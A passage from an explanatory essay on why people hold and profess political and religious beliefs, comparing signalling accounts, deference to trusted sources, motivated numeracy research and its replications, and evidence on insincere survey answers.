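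Hanson described this outcome in July 1997, replying to readers of his essay on clothes. He wrote that each signal lumps together several types of people, and the receiver can at best respond to the average type who sends it. The 25 disloyal believers get more trust than they deserve, and the 50 loyal ones get less. Nobody can tell the two groups apart, including a sceptical outsider who wants to know whether a particular believer is sincere.

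The game also assumes that the people who gain most from acceptance are the most loyal, which real groups can't rely on. Williams expects signalling beliefs to be most common among people desperate for a group to accept them, such as those of low status. Some of these people will be loyal because they have nowhere else to go. Others may want acceptance badly but only for a few months, and holding the belief would not help the group tell them from the loyal ones.

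### Funkhouser on beliefs as signals

The philosopher Eric Funkhouser argues in *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling* (2021) that some beliefs are literally signals, even though they can't be seen the way tails and degrees can. He defines a signal as something that evolution, culture or individual learning has designed or selected to communicate information, so that a receiver detects it and behaves differently.

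Funkhouser explains in stages how beliefs can become signals. Some animals respond only to one another's bodies and movements, as when a frog's bright colour warns off a predator. A turtle might have something like a belief about where a worm is without recognising that other turtles are also after worms. Among such animals, a belief is useful only if it helps its owner get what it wants, so accurate beliefs tend to be favoured. Other animals can recognise that behaviour has a purpose, and purposeful behaviour can then become a signal. Humans also attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to one another, which Funkhouser calls mindreading and says children normally begin to do at around 15 months. Once people can detect what others believe and treat them differently because of it, a belief can spread or persist because of that treatment.

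Only lasting beliefs that many people share and discuss in front of one another are candidates for signals. A colleague's opinion about the best route home, for example, reveals nothing about her loyalties. *A tribal mind* (Funkhouser, 2020) gives religious belief and the denial of climate change as examples. Funkhouser's *Thoughts for Sale* (2022), published by Cardiff University for general readers, makes the same case with an analogy from his father's career in large bakeries. The production staff tried to make good bread and the sales staff tried to get shops to take it, and a brand could sell well because of its salesmen. He thinks that our minds, likewise, have beliefs for use and beliefs for sale.

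Funkhouser answers the objection that beliefs are invisible by appealing to mindreading. People infer what someone believes from her words, actions and facial expressions, and they are right often enough for the inference to be worthwhile. Williams adds that hearers would learn nothing from what someone claimed to believe if everyone knew that people's words bore no relation to their thoughts.

This shows that beliefs can be visible enough to be signals, but not that a belief signals anything the assertion alone couldn't. On Funkhouser's account, the audience infers from what a man says that he denies climate change, and from this that he is a Republican. But they could infer his party directly from what he says. In the commune, a newcomer who only claimed to believe in the sleepless founder would suffer the same ridicule and earn the same trust as a sincere believer. Brusse and colleagues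 point out that a signalling model could explain church collections even if nobody in the congregation believed in God.

Williams concedes that asserting a belief is often enough to signal loyalty, whether or not the person holds it. He mentions an American poll before the 2020 election in which 62% of Democrats said they would rather a giant meteor extinguished all human life than see Donald Trump re-elected. Almost none of them can have meant it. Like Trivers, he argues that people go on to believe what they assert because it is difficult to keep up a pretence. Joshi, in *Socially Motivated Belief and Its Epistemic Discontents*, adds that a liar who thinks of himself as honest may feel uncomfortable. These burdens are small for somebody who mentions a subject twice a year and large for an activist who talks about it every day, so the argument that people sincerely believe what they assert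 is stronger for committed members of a movement than for its casual supporters.

In *Showing our seams* (2018), Levy replied that Funkhouser's first paper on the subject was persuasive but too narrow, partly because it left out signals that people send to themselves. A man who isn't sure how devout he is may take his own willingness to affirm a creed as evidence that he is devout, even with nobody else present. Funkhouser has since included such signals in his theory. This brings him closer to Caplan, who thinks people enjoy some beliefs in private, but it also makes the theory harder to test, since removing the audience would no longer remove the reward.

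Levy also faults Funkhouser for leaving out states that fall short of full belief. He thinks these are better candidates than Funkhouser's signalling beliefs for a distinct psychological kind. One example would be symbolic credence, an attitude that resembles belief but serves to mark group identity. Funkhouser maintains that his signals are full beliefs, because they lead people to vote and to pass moral judgement. Williams, however, expects a signalling belief to be oddly cut off from the holder's other beliefs and behaviour. That would support Levy, as do crony beliefs that people ignore when acting on them would be inconvenient.

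### "I am one of you"

In *Socially adaptive belief*, Williams argues more broadly that people sometimes form beliefs according to unconscious expectations of how others will react, and that others often reward ungrounded beliefs and punish reasonable ones. His post *The Social Roots of Irrationality* divides these beliefs into two categories. Some, such as a flattering view of ourselves or a hostile view of our rivals, benefit us only if we can get other people to share them. Other beliefs signal our traits and loyalties, and these can benefit us even if the listener thinks they are ridiculous. For example, a member of the commune who tells a stranger that the founder never slept identifies himself as a member even if the stranger doesn't believe him.

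The simplest thing a belief can signal is membership in a group, and the signal need not require any sacrifice. Brusse and colleagues compare this to a motorist and a pedestrian working out who will give way, where neither gains by misleading the other. People who want to marry and raise children among others with the same customs are in a similar position, and a shared religious practice lets them find one another quickly. A belief can signal membership only if outsiders rarely express it.

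An absurd claim may signal loyalty better than a sensible one. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby argues this in an essay that Shannon (2018) reposted in *how coalitional instincts make weird*. Honest people on any side might state a practical truth, so stating one reveals nothing about their loyalties. Hardly anyone would state an extraordinary falsehood or a wild exaggeration unless it expressed their identity, because nothing an outsider observed would prompt them to say it.

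Some invented figures make the point clearer. Suppose that 100 members of the commune and 100 outsiders attend a fair.

- *"The commune grows good tomatoes."* Ninety members and 90 outsiders say so. Someone who says it is as likely to be an outsider as a member.
- *"The founder never slept."* Thirty members and one outsider say so. The chance that a speaker is a member is 30 out of 31, or 97%.
- *"The town council once cheated the commune out of a field."* This is true, but few outsiders remember it or care. Sixty members and two outsiders say so, and the chance that a speaker is a member is again 97%.

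A statement signals membership to the extent that members say it more often than outsiders do. Outsiders may not say it because it is absurd, or because it doesn't interest them. In the model in *The origin and function of arbitrary signals*, the statements people make to show which side of a controversy they are on need have no connection with the controversy, as long as others treat them as signs. So the theory does not imply that a belief that marks a group is false, or even doubtful. Silence is also weak evidence that someone is an outsider, since 70 of the 169 people at the fair who don't mention the founder's sleep are members.

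There is also a limit to how absurd a sincere belief can be. Williams proposes a "rationalisation constraint", by which people can talk themselves into a belief only if they can find plausible-sounding reasons for it. Joshi argues that 2 + 2 = 5 would therefore make a hopeless tribal belief, while someone who picked the right historical examples could believe that almost anything was the main cause of income inequality. A group with a strange creed has to give its members arguments for it or make them afraid to ask for any. Simler, in Melting Asphalt's *Religious Beliefs are Shibboleths*, emphasises fear. Once a community treats heresy as a form of cheating, he argues, its members can come to believe almost anything, so the crazier their beliefs, the stronger the community must be.

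### "I will not defect"

A group often wants to know whether its members will stay when another group makes them a better offer. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier suggested in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that an extreme statement can provide this assurance by making the speaker unwelcome everywhere else. *Do conspiracy theories efficiently signal coalition membership?* (Mus, Bor and Petersen, 2022) describes two ways to do this. A person can adopt a fringe belief that most people find ridiculous, or insult outsiders' competence or motives so that they would not want the person back. A conspiracy theory often does both, since it defies common opinion and accuses somebody of a crime.

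Brusse and colleagues discuss a close parallel in gang tattoos. A tattoo does no harm to a man who stays in the gang, but it could get him killed if he tried to join another, so only the loyal will want one. Suppose nobody minds what members of the commune believe while they stay, but a believer who leaves can't find work or friends and so loses 8 points. A loyal newcomer who adopts the belief gets the full 10 points, but a disloyal one would get 4 − 8 = −4, so he stays away. The belief now separates the two types perfectly, and nobody suffers the penalty, because those who would leave never join. An observer who measured the penalties believers actually suffer would find none and might wrongly conclude that the belief was cheap talk.

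The comparison with a tattoo is imperfect because people can take back an opinion, and groups are often glad to welcome someone who has turned against their opponents. A belief cuts someone off from outsiders only if they know who expressed it and refuse to forgive it. Mus and colleagues observe that people who post conspiracy theories anonymously risk little, but they also cite research that found that people who share such theories expect others to think badly of them and exclude them.

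Mus and colleagues tested whether conspiracy theories signal a speaker's side more clearly than ordinary justifications do. American participants saw photographs of eight young men, four black and four white, each with a statement about the environment. Four of the men wanted more protection and four wanted less. Some participants read ordinary justifications for each position and others read conspiratorial ones. After listing countries for a minute, participants had to match the statements to the faces. People who mentally sort speakers into sides will confuse two speakers on the same side more often than two on opposite sides, so the mistakes show how strongly participants sorted the men by position. The theory predicts stronger sorting among those who read the conspiratorial justifications.

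In the first experiment, with 1,147 participants, both groups sorted the speakers by position, and the conspiratorial statements made no significant difference. If anything, sorting was weaker with them than without (effect sizes of 0.10 and 0.15). Participants may have put conspiracy theorists from both sides into one category, so in the second experiment, with 1,195 participants, only one side used conspiracy theories. Sorting was then stronger with conspiracy theories than without, as predicted (0.21 and 0.15), but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

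The result is weak evidence against the theory. The conspiratorial statements were only moderately more conspiratorial than the ordinary ones (about one point in ratings collected beforehand), and participants were not much divided over the environment. The experiment also measured how people sort strangers into sides, which bears more on "I am one of you" than on "I will not defect". Nobody asked participants which speaker they would trust to stay loyal, and the claim about burned bridges depends on their answer.

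Holding a belief may make someone less likely to leave a group, as well as showing that he is unlikely to. *The Agential View of Misfortune* notes that beliefs which express commitment can motivate people to act on it. A newcomer who adopts the creed to win trust may become loyal through believing it. The game can't represent this, because it fixes the number of loyal people at the start. Brusse and colleagues contrast signalling models with a theory of "credibility enhancing displays", in which onlookers see someone make a sacrifice for a belief, conclude that he is sincere, and adopt the belief themselves. Both processes may occur in the same congregation, but signalling sorts people by a quality they already have, while these displays can change how many people have it.

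### "I am clever" and "I care"

People also use opinions to advertise personal qualities unrelated to group membership. Pinker (2005), in *So how does the mind work?*, argues that beliefs expressed in public show off their holders' intellectual skill, which rewards clever and extravagant beliefs over merely true ones. He thinks this explains much of academic life. A dull person will struggle to invent an ingenious argument and defend it against questions, so doing this well is evidence of ability. But anyone can copy the argument's conclusion, and once many people have, holding it shows only that they have listened to someone clever. People who want to seem clever therefore have a reason to move away from their group's accepted opinion, while people who want to seem loyal have a reason to repeat it.

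Caring is harder to signal with a belief. In 1997 one of Hanson's readers, Lee Daniel Crocker, suggested that some people might be active Democrats to look as if they cared about the poor without doing the work of helping them. Hanson agreed that this could happen, and the suggestion prompted his remark about the average sender. A compassionate opinion is hardly any harder for a callous person to hold than for a kind one. If the two get similar benefits from it, the game's first row applies, and everyone adopts the opinion. Holding it then does little to show that someone cares, although people who reject it may still be penalised. Giving money or time separates the two types better, because callous people would prefer not to make those sacrifices.

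To check whether a belief is a signal, we therefore need to know what it is supposed to signal, because that affects what we should expect to see. A belief that signals membership needs outsiders who don't share it, but holding it need not involve any sacrifice. A belief that promises loyalty works only if people who desert the group are penalized. Someone who uses a belief to look clever will tend to drop it when it becomes common.

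### Whether the reward keeps the belief in place

Even an informative belief might be only a cue. The retired engineer formed her view of climate change by reading about it, but the view also hints at her politics, and her friends may like her better for it. On Funkhouser's definition, a belief is a signal only if something selected it because it communicates. This requires that beliefs vary, that people retain them or pass them on, and that the ones with better social results last longer or spread further.

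Funkhouser says he reaches his conclusions by analysis, not experiment. He shows that signalling beliefs could arise under conditions that humans seem to meet. He also thinks that biological evolution has produced mostly general tendencies, such as thinking well of oneself, and that culture and individual learning account for most particular signals. Evidence that a specific belief is a signal therefore has to come from its history, including whether people adopted it after the rewards appeared and whether they gave it up, or lost interest in it, after the rewards stopped.

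Joshi's test needs less information. He advises us to be suspicious of a belief when the believer has little personally at stake, an audience is interested, and the belief is neither obvious nor easy to verify. The first two conditions are much like Hanson's from 1997. Rewards could easily have distorted a belief that meets these conditions, which is a good reason for caution, but the engineer's opinion meets all three.

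Joshi also points out that opinions cluster. If you know an American's position on abortion and the minimum wage, you can predict fairly well what they think about guns, immigration and climate change, although the arguments about these subjects have little in common. Signalling easily explains this, because beliefs that signal loyalty to the same group need no logical connection. But someone who trusted a single party, newspaper or circle of friends on every subject would end up with the same opinions, and would hold them sincerely without any reward.

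## The rival view that people believe what trusted sources tell them

Neil Levy and Joseph Sommer think trust in sources can explain much political and religious belief without appealing to social reward. In their view, believers want the truth but can see very little of the evidence, so they rely on other people. If that is right, stubbornness, inaction and agreement with one's friends need not be signs of a crony belief, because an honest person in the same position would show all three.

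### Scattered evidence

Sommer's *In the Mind or in the World?* (2026) starts with a contrast that has persuaded several theorists that the mind contains two kinds of belief. A man who thinks there is milk in the fridge will act on that belief and drop it as soon as he opens the door and sees none. But his opinions about God or the economy may have little effect on what he does and may survive almost any argument. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen concludes that many such opinions are symbolic credences, which he thinks are more like imagination than belief.

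Sommer thinks the difference comes from where the evidence is rather than from the mind. He calls evidence local when the person can inspect it. A logical deduction contains everything needed to check its conclusion, and the evidence for what we perceive is nearly as easy to inspect. In politics, people can't inspect most of the relevant evidence.

Two neighbours might disagree about whether new bus lanes have hurt the shops in their town. One works in a bakery that has lost customers, and the other has a sister whose café is busier than ever. Neither will ever see the full evidence, which would be the accounts of several hundred shops, so they can disagree without either being foolish. When the baker hears about the café, she learns about only one of those shops, so it would be odd if she changed her mind. Her opinion also rarely shows in her behaviour, because little in an ordinary day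 reminds her of it or calls on her to act on it. Sommer explains religious inaction in the same way. Some research finds a "Sunday effect", in which religious people behave better on the day that reminds them of their religion.

Sommer also borrows the idea of uncertainty absorption from James March and Herbert Simon's 1958 work on organisations, in which people pass on conclusions without the evidence and reasoning behind them. A council analyst may estimate that the bus lanes' effect on sales was between a 6% fall and a 4% rise, but a voter may hear only that "the bus lanes did no harm". The voter doesn't know what her belief rests on, so no opponent can conclusively refute it. Sommer thinks this explains much of what looks like immunity to evidence.

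### Deferring when all the evidence is on the page

Levy, in *Belief and the failure to act or infer* (2026), replies that Sommer is right about scattered evidence but overstates its importance. He thinks deference is most of the explanation. Evidence on politics is usually both scattered and hard to interpret, so it is easy to mistake one cause for the other. To separate them, Levy looks for cases where we have all the evidence in front of us and should still defer. One example is a long mathematical proof, which most people can't tell is valid even though nothing outside it is relevant.

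His best case is the Monty Hall problem. A prize is hidden behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two to show that it is empty, then lets the contestant switch. Switching wins two-thirds of the time, but most people think it makes no difference because the two remaining doors look equally likely. The first choice is right only one time in three, and the host can always find an empty door to open, so this gives the contestant no information about that choice. The other two times in three, the prize is behind the door the host left closed.

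When Marilyn vos Savant explained this in *Parade* magazine, more than 10,000 people wrote in to deride her, including some with doctorates in mathematics. They had everything they needed to work out the answer, and Levy says that they would have done better to defer to her. But it can be hard to defer well, since a reader who went by qualifications would have found doctorates on the wrong side. Levy says that much of becoming an expert is learning whom to defer to, and that experts, too, see only part of the evidence and rely on tools and theories taken from others.

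Someone who has deferred to experts can reasonably ignore arguments they can't answer, because they can reason that if an argument were any good, the experts would already have taken it into account. Levy thinks they should change their mind only if they get strong evidence that the experts have changed theirs, never held that view, or are unreliable. Funkhouser's signalling theory instead explains this stubbornness by the need to show loyalty, which a belief that people gave up at the first objection would do poorly.

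Deference also explains why people disagree. We look for sources who know more than we do and share our values, and politicians on our own side seem to meet both conditions. People on different sides therefore defer to different apparent experts. If scattered evidence were the main problem, we could expect reading every shop's accounts to bring the two neighbours much closer together. If Levy is right, each would want to know what someone they trusted made of the figures.

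This kind of reasoning can excuse too much, because a conspiracy theorist can also say that the people he trusts must have an answer. *Trust in Expertise and Deflection of Counterevidence* uses probability theory to separate modest cases, in which a layperson leaves a puzzle for the experts, from sweeping, indefensible ones. Its example is the change in official American advice on masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

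There is some evidence that people judge political sources sensibly. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* describes how a rational listener should respond to a source who may be knowledgeable and may be biased. In two studies, participants' judgements changed roughly as the model predicted, although sometimes by too much or too little. Sources were more persuasive when their claims went against their own political leaning, as a Republican senator's would if he said that a Republican tax cut had failed. People who simply repeated their own side's claims wouldn't make this distinction.

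### Thin beliefs

People who defer to others often learn only the conclusion. Levy calls such beliefs impoverished, because they have few connections to the holder's other beliefs. He uses evolution as an example. Most people who accept it learned about it from teachers or parents, and psychologists have found that even people with some college education in the subject often reason in ways that conflict with it. People who have learned only that life on Earth has a common ancestor can believe it and say so in an exam without knowing what it implies about, for instance, how a population of birds would respond to a colder climate.

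Levy says the same of moral beliefs. He believes all people are equal but finds it hard to know exactly how to act consistently with that. *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* (2024) makes the argument about religion. Van Leeuwen observes that many religious people don't act and infer as believers should, and concludes that they aren't genuine believers. Levy answers that what these people believe, rather than the attitude they take to it, explains many of these cases, though far from all.

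This complicates Yudkowsky's test of whether a belief predicts anything. The word "retropositional" fails that test, but a student who had merely memorised "E = mc²" couldn't predict anything with it either, although a physicist could. So when someone can't name an experience her belief leads her to expect, it may show only that she learned the belief second-hand.

Thin content doesn't explain every case in which people fail to act on a belief. Some beliefs have obvious implications for action, such as the belief that criminals are abusing children at a named restaurant, and Levy thinks many people who report believing such things are not sincere.

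### Does group loyalty bend people's reasoning?

The people Sommer and Levy describe may be wrong, but they aren't protecting their standing with anyone. Dan Kahan, of Yale Law School, argues that on some subjects people do weigh evidence to stay in good standing with their group, because the incentives Hanson and Simler describe give them a reason to. This habit is known as identity-protective reasoning.

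Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this against the common view that people disagree about risks because they don't understand science. In the spring of 2013, they gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of thinking carefully about them. Each participant also saw the results of an invented study. In one version, it was a trial of a skin cream:

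| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants didn't see the last column, and they had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse. The cream did harm, since a smaller share of the people who used it got better than of those who didn't. Most people conclude that it works because they notice that 223 is more than 75 or more than 107. For other participants, the same four numbers showed whether crime fell or rose in cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer.

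Fifty-nine percent of participants got the problem wrong. Democrats and Republicans did equally well on the skin cream version, which three-quarters of the most numerate tenth got right. Only 57% of that tenth got the gun control version right. People were much better at reading the table when the correct answer suited their politics. This gap was 25 percentage points among participants with three correct answers on the numeracy test and 45 points among those with seven.

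Kahan and colleagues infer that numerate people stopped at the obvious answer when they liked it and did the arithmetic when they didn't. If so, better education wouldn't help, and might even make such disputes worse. But the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could have been as low as 4.

### The replications

Researchers have repeatedly replicated the first part of this result, that people read data more accurately when it supports their side, but have mostly failed to replicate the second, that numerate people do this more.

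Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted ten earlier attempts to reproduce the numeracy effect. One attempt, in Australia, succeeded. Six failed and three had mixed results. This count is cruder than a pooled estimate because it gives small and large studies the same weight. Kahan and Peters had replied that the early failed studies used small samples of people who were easy to recruit and not typical of Americans.

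Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet this objection. They asked one of the original researchers whether their survey panel was representative enough, and registered their plan in advance. In January 2022, 2,355 Americans read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation, with the numbers from the original study. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better, by the same amount whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the subject Kahan used, the gap was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. That is the opposite of his result, although the difference between the halves could have been due to chance.

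Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, gave Kahan's two problems to 1,000 American adults recruited online. They found a numeracy effect when they compared people by their prior views on gun control, but not when they compared them by political identity. The study was weaker as a preregistered test because they registered their plan after analysing the first 429 responses. They also showed participants the same data as shaded lines, which make it easier to compare proportions. Accuracy was 75% higher with the lines than with the table, whether the data supported or contradicted people's politics. Much of the error in Kahan's experiment may therefore have been ordinary difficulty with fractions.

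Other studies support the same conclusion. In *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, participants were more accurate when the correct answer suited their political views, regardless of their numeracy or how hard the problem was. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, more numerate people were less biased overall, but numeracy made no difference to how strongly people's attitudes skewed their judgements.

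Some evidence favours Kahan. PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* describes a survey by Brittany Shoots-Reinhard of Ohio State University and her colleagues, who questioned 1,267 Americans in five waves between February and July 2020. Liberals and conservatives who scored well on tests of numeracy and vocabulary disagreed more about COVID-19 than those who scored poorly. But the survey measured opinions, not how well people read a table. People with large vocabularies probably follow the news more closely and know better what their own side's leaders are saying, so we would see the same pattern if they sincerely trusted those leaders.

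On balance, politics seems to affect how people read data, by about 9 percentage points in the best study. Numerate people seem no more prone to this than others. Identity-protective reasoning could explain the effect, but so could a more innocent process.

### Honest people with different starting points

Democrats and Republicans differ in what they believe as well as in whom they want to please. Someone has good reason to doubt a study that contradicts much of what she already thinks, even if she has never considered how her friends would react. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) raised this objection to Kahan in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*. People who score well on reasoning tests may simply rely more on what they believed before they saw the new evidence. In some surveys, the most reflective liberals and conservatives disagree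 most about climate change. *Pro-Science Beliefs* describes a related argument that politically motivated reasoning may not be directly responsible for this either.

An invented example shows how large the effect of priors can be. Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that banning concealed handguns reduces crime, and Bob thinks there is a 20% chance. They read a study reporting that a ban reduced crime. They both believe that half of such studies are sound and always get the right answer, and that the other half are flawed and equally likely to report either result.

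For Ann, the chance that the study is sound and reports a reduction is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The chance that it is flawed and reports a reduction is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. After seeing the result, she should put the probability that the study is sound at 0.40 ÷ 0.65, or 62%. For Bob, the first number is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the second is unchanged, so he should put the probability at 0.10 ÷ 0.35, or 29%. The same method gives their new opinions of the ban.

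| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ban reduces crime, before reading | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that the study is sound, after reading | 62% | 29% |
| Chance that the ban reduces crime, after reading | 92% | 43% |

Ann thinks the study is probably good and Bob thinks it is probably bad, although neither has made a mistake and both want only the truth. If it had reported that the ban increased crime, their ratings would have been reversed. Bob has still learned from the study. He has moved further than Ann, and the gap between their beliefs has shrunk from 60 points to 49. An experimenter who saw only their ratings of the study might accuse both of bias.

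Bob will learn less if he also distrusts the people who do this research. If he thinks that flawed studies on guns always report that bans work, because the researchers want that result, he should conclude that the study has only a 17% chance of being sound, and his belief that the ban works should rise to only 33%. Two people who trust different sources can therefore read the same studies for years and still hold very different beliefs.

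The example doesn't fully answer Kahan, because he asked participants what the table showed, not whether they believed it. Ann and Bob should both be able to see that 75% is less than 84%. But priors can affect how hard people look. People will recheck a thermometer that reads 35 degrees in a snowstorm, but not one that reads zero. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* argues that the numeracy effect shows a motive to reason but no motivated reasoning. Kahan defines motivated reasoning as unconsciously fitting one's assessment of facts to some goal other than their truth, and a person who checks a surprising answer is trying to get it right.

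Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by also accounting for participants' prior beliefs about the subject. The advantage from an answer that suited people's politics fell only slightly, from 9.3 points to 8.1, and agreement with prior beliefs gave a further advantage of 6 points. This suggests that political identity has an effect separate from prior beliefs. But a short survey can measure prior beliefs only roughly, so some of the apparent effect of political identity may come from beliefs the survey missed.

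A cleverer method removes the effect of priors. Researchers ask a participant to estimate something, such as a gun law's effect on homicides, by giving a number she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. They then send her a message that the true figure is higher, or that it is lower, and ask how likely the message is to come from a truthful source. She has already judged the two messages equally plausible, so she should trust them equally, whatever she believed beforehand. If she trusts a message more when she likes it, her priors can't be the reason.

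*The Fake News Effect* (2020) used this method to measure how much more people trusted news that favoured their party than news that favoured the other. Age, income and religion made little difference to the size of the bias. *Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning* (2020) applied the method to messages about participants' own test performance, and found that men trusted good news about themselves more than women did.

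These experiments are better evidence than Kahan's that people's wishes affect their judgement, but they don't show that the wishes are social. Participants' friends had little reason to care how they did on an anonymous online test, so those who believed flattering news were probably pleasing themselves, as Caplan would expect.

The objection about priors also leaves open where the priors came from. Ann may have got her 80% from a newspaper she trusts, in which case she is deferring to it. Or she may have settled on it because her friends would be appalled by anything else, which would make it a crony belief. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so ordinary updating can explain how she responds to a new study, but it doesn't show whether the belief she started with was a crony belief.

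### Why some second-hand beliefs cause anger

Kahan points out that very few facts become symbols of group identity. Americans are not divided over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether mobile phones give off dangerous radiation, though hardly any of them have checked. Levy's view can explain this, since the sources people trust mostly agree on these questions. It also implies that people will disagree when the sources they trust disagree.

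He can also explain some of the anger. Someone who believes, from sources they trust, that a policy will kill thousands of people has good reason to be angry with its supporters. But trusted sources also disagree about how much salt we should eat, which is a matter of life and death for many people, and people rarely get angry with someone who has heard different advice. It is hard to see why people should get so much angrier over second-hand opinions about gun control than over second-hand opinions about diet if both are only attempts to get at the truth.

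Trust is even less able to explain why people display their beliefs. Trusting a source gives people a reason to believe something, and to act on it if the occasion arises, but little reason to announce it to friends who already agree or to be proud of it. People rely entirely on others for weather forecasts, yet they don't advertise their belief in them, and they drop yesterday's forecast without embarrassment when a new one comes out.

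Levy could answer that we choose political sources partly because they share our values, so an attack on the source feels like an attack on us. That is plausible, but it brings back group loyalty, so deference and social reward would both be part of the explanation. If a man reads a newspaper because everyone he likes reads it, and sincerely believes what it prints, his friends' approval has shaped his opinions even if he never weighs evidence dishonestly.

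Subjects can also become heated quickly. Shoots-Reinhard says that when her group began its COVID-19 survey in February 2020, it had "no idea how huge the effects of ideology would become". Nearly everyone's beliefs about the virus were second-hand in both February and July. If party leaders began to disagree between those months, Levy's theory can explain why their followers did too. It does much less to explain why strangers came to judge which side a person was on by whether they wore a mask.

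## The rival view that people say things they do not believe

Simler and Levy give different explanations for why someone might believe that the other party rigs elections, but both apply only if he does believe it. A survey records only his answer. He may have chosen it to cheer for his party, to annoy the pollster, or because he wasn't reading. The more people answer for reasons like these, the fewer strange beliefs there are to explain.

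Philosophers who doubt such reports make two claims. Some say the report is insincere, because the speaker privately thinks otherwise or knows he has no idea. Others say he is sincere but his attitude is something other than belief, such as Van Leeuwen's symbolic credence. These claims are easy to confuse because both explain how people can say extraordinary things and then go on behaving as before.

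### What each claim predicts

Levy says people may report beliefs they don't have because they want to show allegiance, find the answer funny, or are wrong about their own minds. Political scientists have mostly studied the first of these reasons. They use the term "expressive responding" for giving a survey answer to show support for a side without believing the answer.

Malka and Adelman point out in *Expressive Survey Responding* that this definition requires both a wish to support a side and a misreport. Someone who says that her party's president has done well may believe it and also be showing support, so a partisan motive alone doesn't make an answer insincere. They describe a milder process that researchers call congenial inference. A respondent who has no settled view of the unemployment rate thinks of one or two things that suit his party and answers accordingly. He isn't lying,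 but he might answer differently if he thought longer.

Van Leeuwen treats symbolic credence as a different attitude from ordinary factual belief, one that resists evidence and guides people only in some settings. Theorists of this kind cite a case from the anthropologist Scott Atran, who studied the Itza', a Maya people with stories about sorcerers who turn into animals. Taken literally, he wrote, such beliefs imply that someone eating a pork chop might be a cannibal, yet the Itza' don't behave as if that were so.

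The table compares these two claims with the view that people sincerely defer to sources they trust.

| | When evidence goes against it | When it calls for action | When the setting changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief from a trusted source | Changes if the source does | Acts on it if he sees what to do | Says the same thing everywhere |
| Insincere report | Has no belief to change | Doesn't act on it, except for show | Drops it when honesty pays better than display |
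| Symbolic credence | Keeps it | Acts on it at a rally or in church, but not where a mistake would be costly | Affirms it even when asked to be honest, but may not bet on it |

Asking people to be honest should have some effect on liars but little on people with symbolic credences, who already think they are being honest. Paying people for correct answers could change what both groups say, and could also make people who were guessing think harder. If payment changes people's answers, some of them weren't reporting a settled belief, but we can't tell which explanation is right.

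### Westra's two concepts of belief

The philosopher Evan Westra also distinguishes two kinds of belief. In *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, he argues that ordinary people use two concepts of belief to keep track of one another. Unlike Van Leeuwen, he stays neutral on whether these concepts correspond to two kinds of attitude in the believer's mind.

People use what Westra calls the epistemic concept of belief to work out what someone thinks is true and predict what she will do. If Sally puts a marble in a basket and someone moves it while she is out, we expect her to look in the basket. If she looks elsewhere, we conclude that we misjudged her belief. People use the symbolic concept to keep track of who belongs to which group and whom they can count on. Westra's example is George, a QAnon follower who told an interviewer on a satirical news programme that Donald Trump was still running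 the government and the military in 2021. When the interviewer suggested that Trump must then be to blame for events in Afghanistan, George said no. Westra expects that George's friends would have accused him of disloyalty if he had admitted that Trump was out of office, whereas nobody would accuse Sally of disloyalty for looking elsewhere.

Some of his evidence is linguistic. Many American lawns have signs that begin "In this house, we believe", followed by progressive slogans, and the signs sound oddly half-hearted if we replace "believe" with "think". In one experiment, participants read about a person who held that aspirin was not a cure, and they chose between the two verbs. When the person's reason was that prayer works better, participants were much more likely to choose "believe" than when the reason was that aspirin had failed before. Researchers have found a similar pattern in Fante,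 Thai, Mandarin and Bislama. In another study, children and adults agreed that if two people disagree about whether germs are large or small, only one can be right. They were more willing to say that both might be right if the disagreement was about whether God can perform miracles.

Levy thinks such differences in wording reflect what the belief is about, so one kind of attitude is enough to explain them. The aspirin experiment is partial evidence against this, because the proposition stayed the same while the reasons for it changed. Westra considers the objection that "believe" merely marks stronger belief, and replies that confidence is separate from importance to a person's identity. He is sure that Toronto is in Canada, but that belief isn't part of his identity, whereas many religious people struggle with doubt about the beliefs that matter most to them.

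His theory is therefore mainly about the audience, and it doesn't show whether George was lying. It predicts that people will punish someone who abandons a symbolic belief but only revise their opinion of someone who changes an ordinary one.

### The inauguration photographs

The clearest evidence that people give insincere answers comes from a question that hardly anyone could honestly get wrong. On Trump's first full day as president in January 2017, his press secretary claimed that his inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever, although photographs plainly showed that Barack Obama's had been larger. Schaffner and Luks surveyed 1,388 American adults over the next two days (*This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, 2017, followed by a journal article in 2018). They showed everyone unlabeled photographs of the two crowds. They asked half of the participants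 which photograph came from which inauguration, and the other half which photograph had more people in it.

| Wrong answers | Trump voters | Clinton voters | Nonvoters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inauguration is this? | 41% | 8% | 21% |
| Which photo has more people? | 15% | 2% | 3% |

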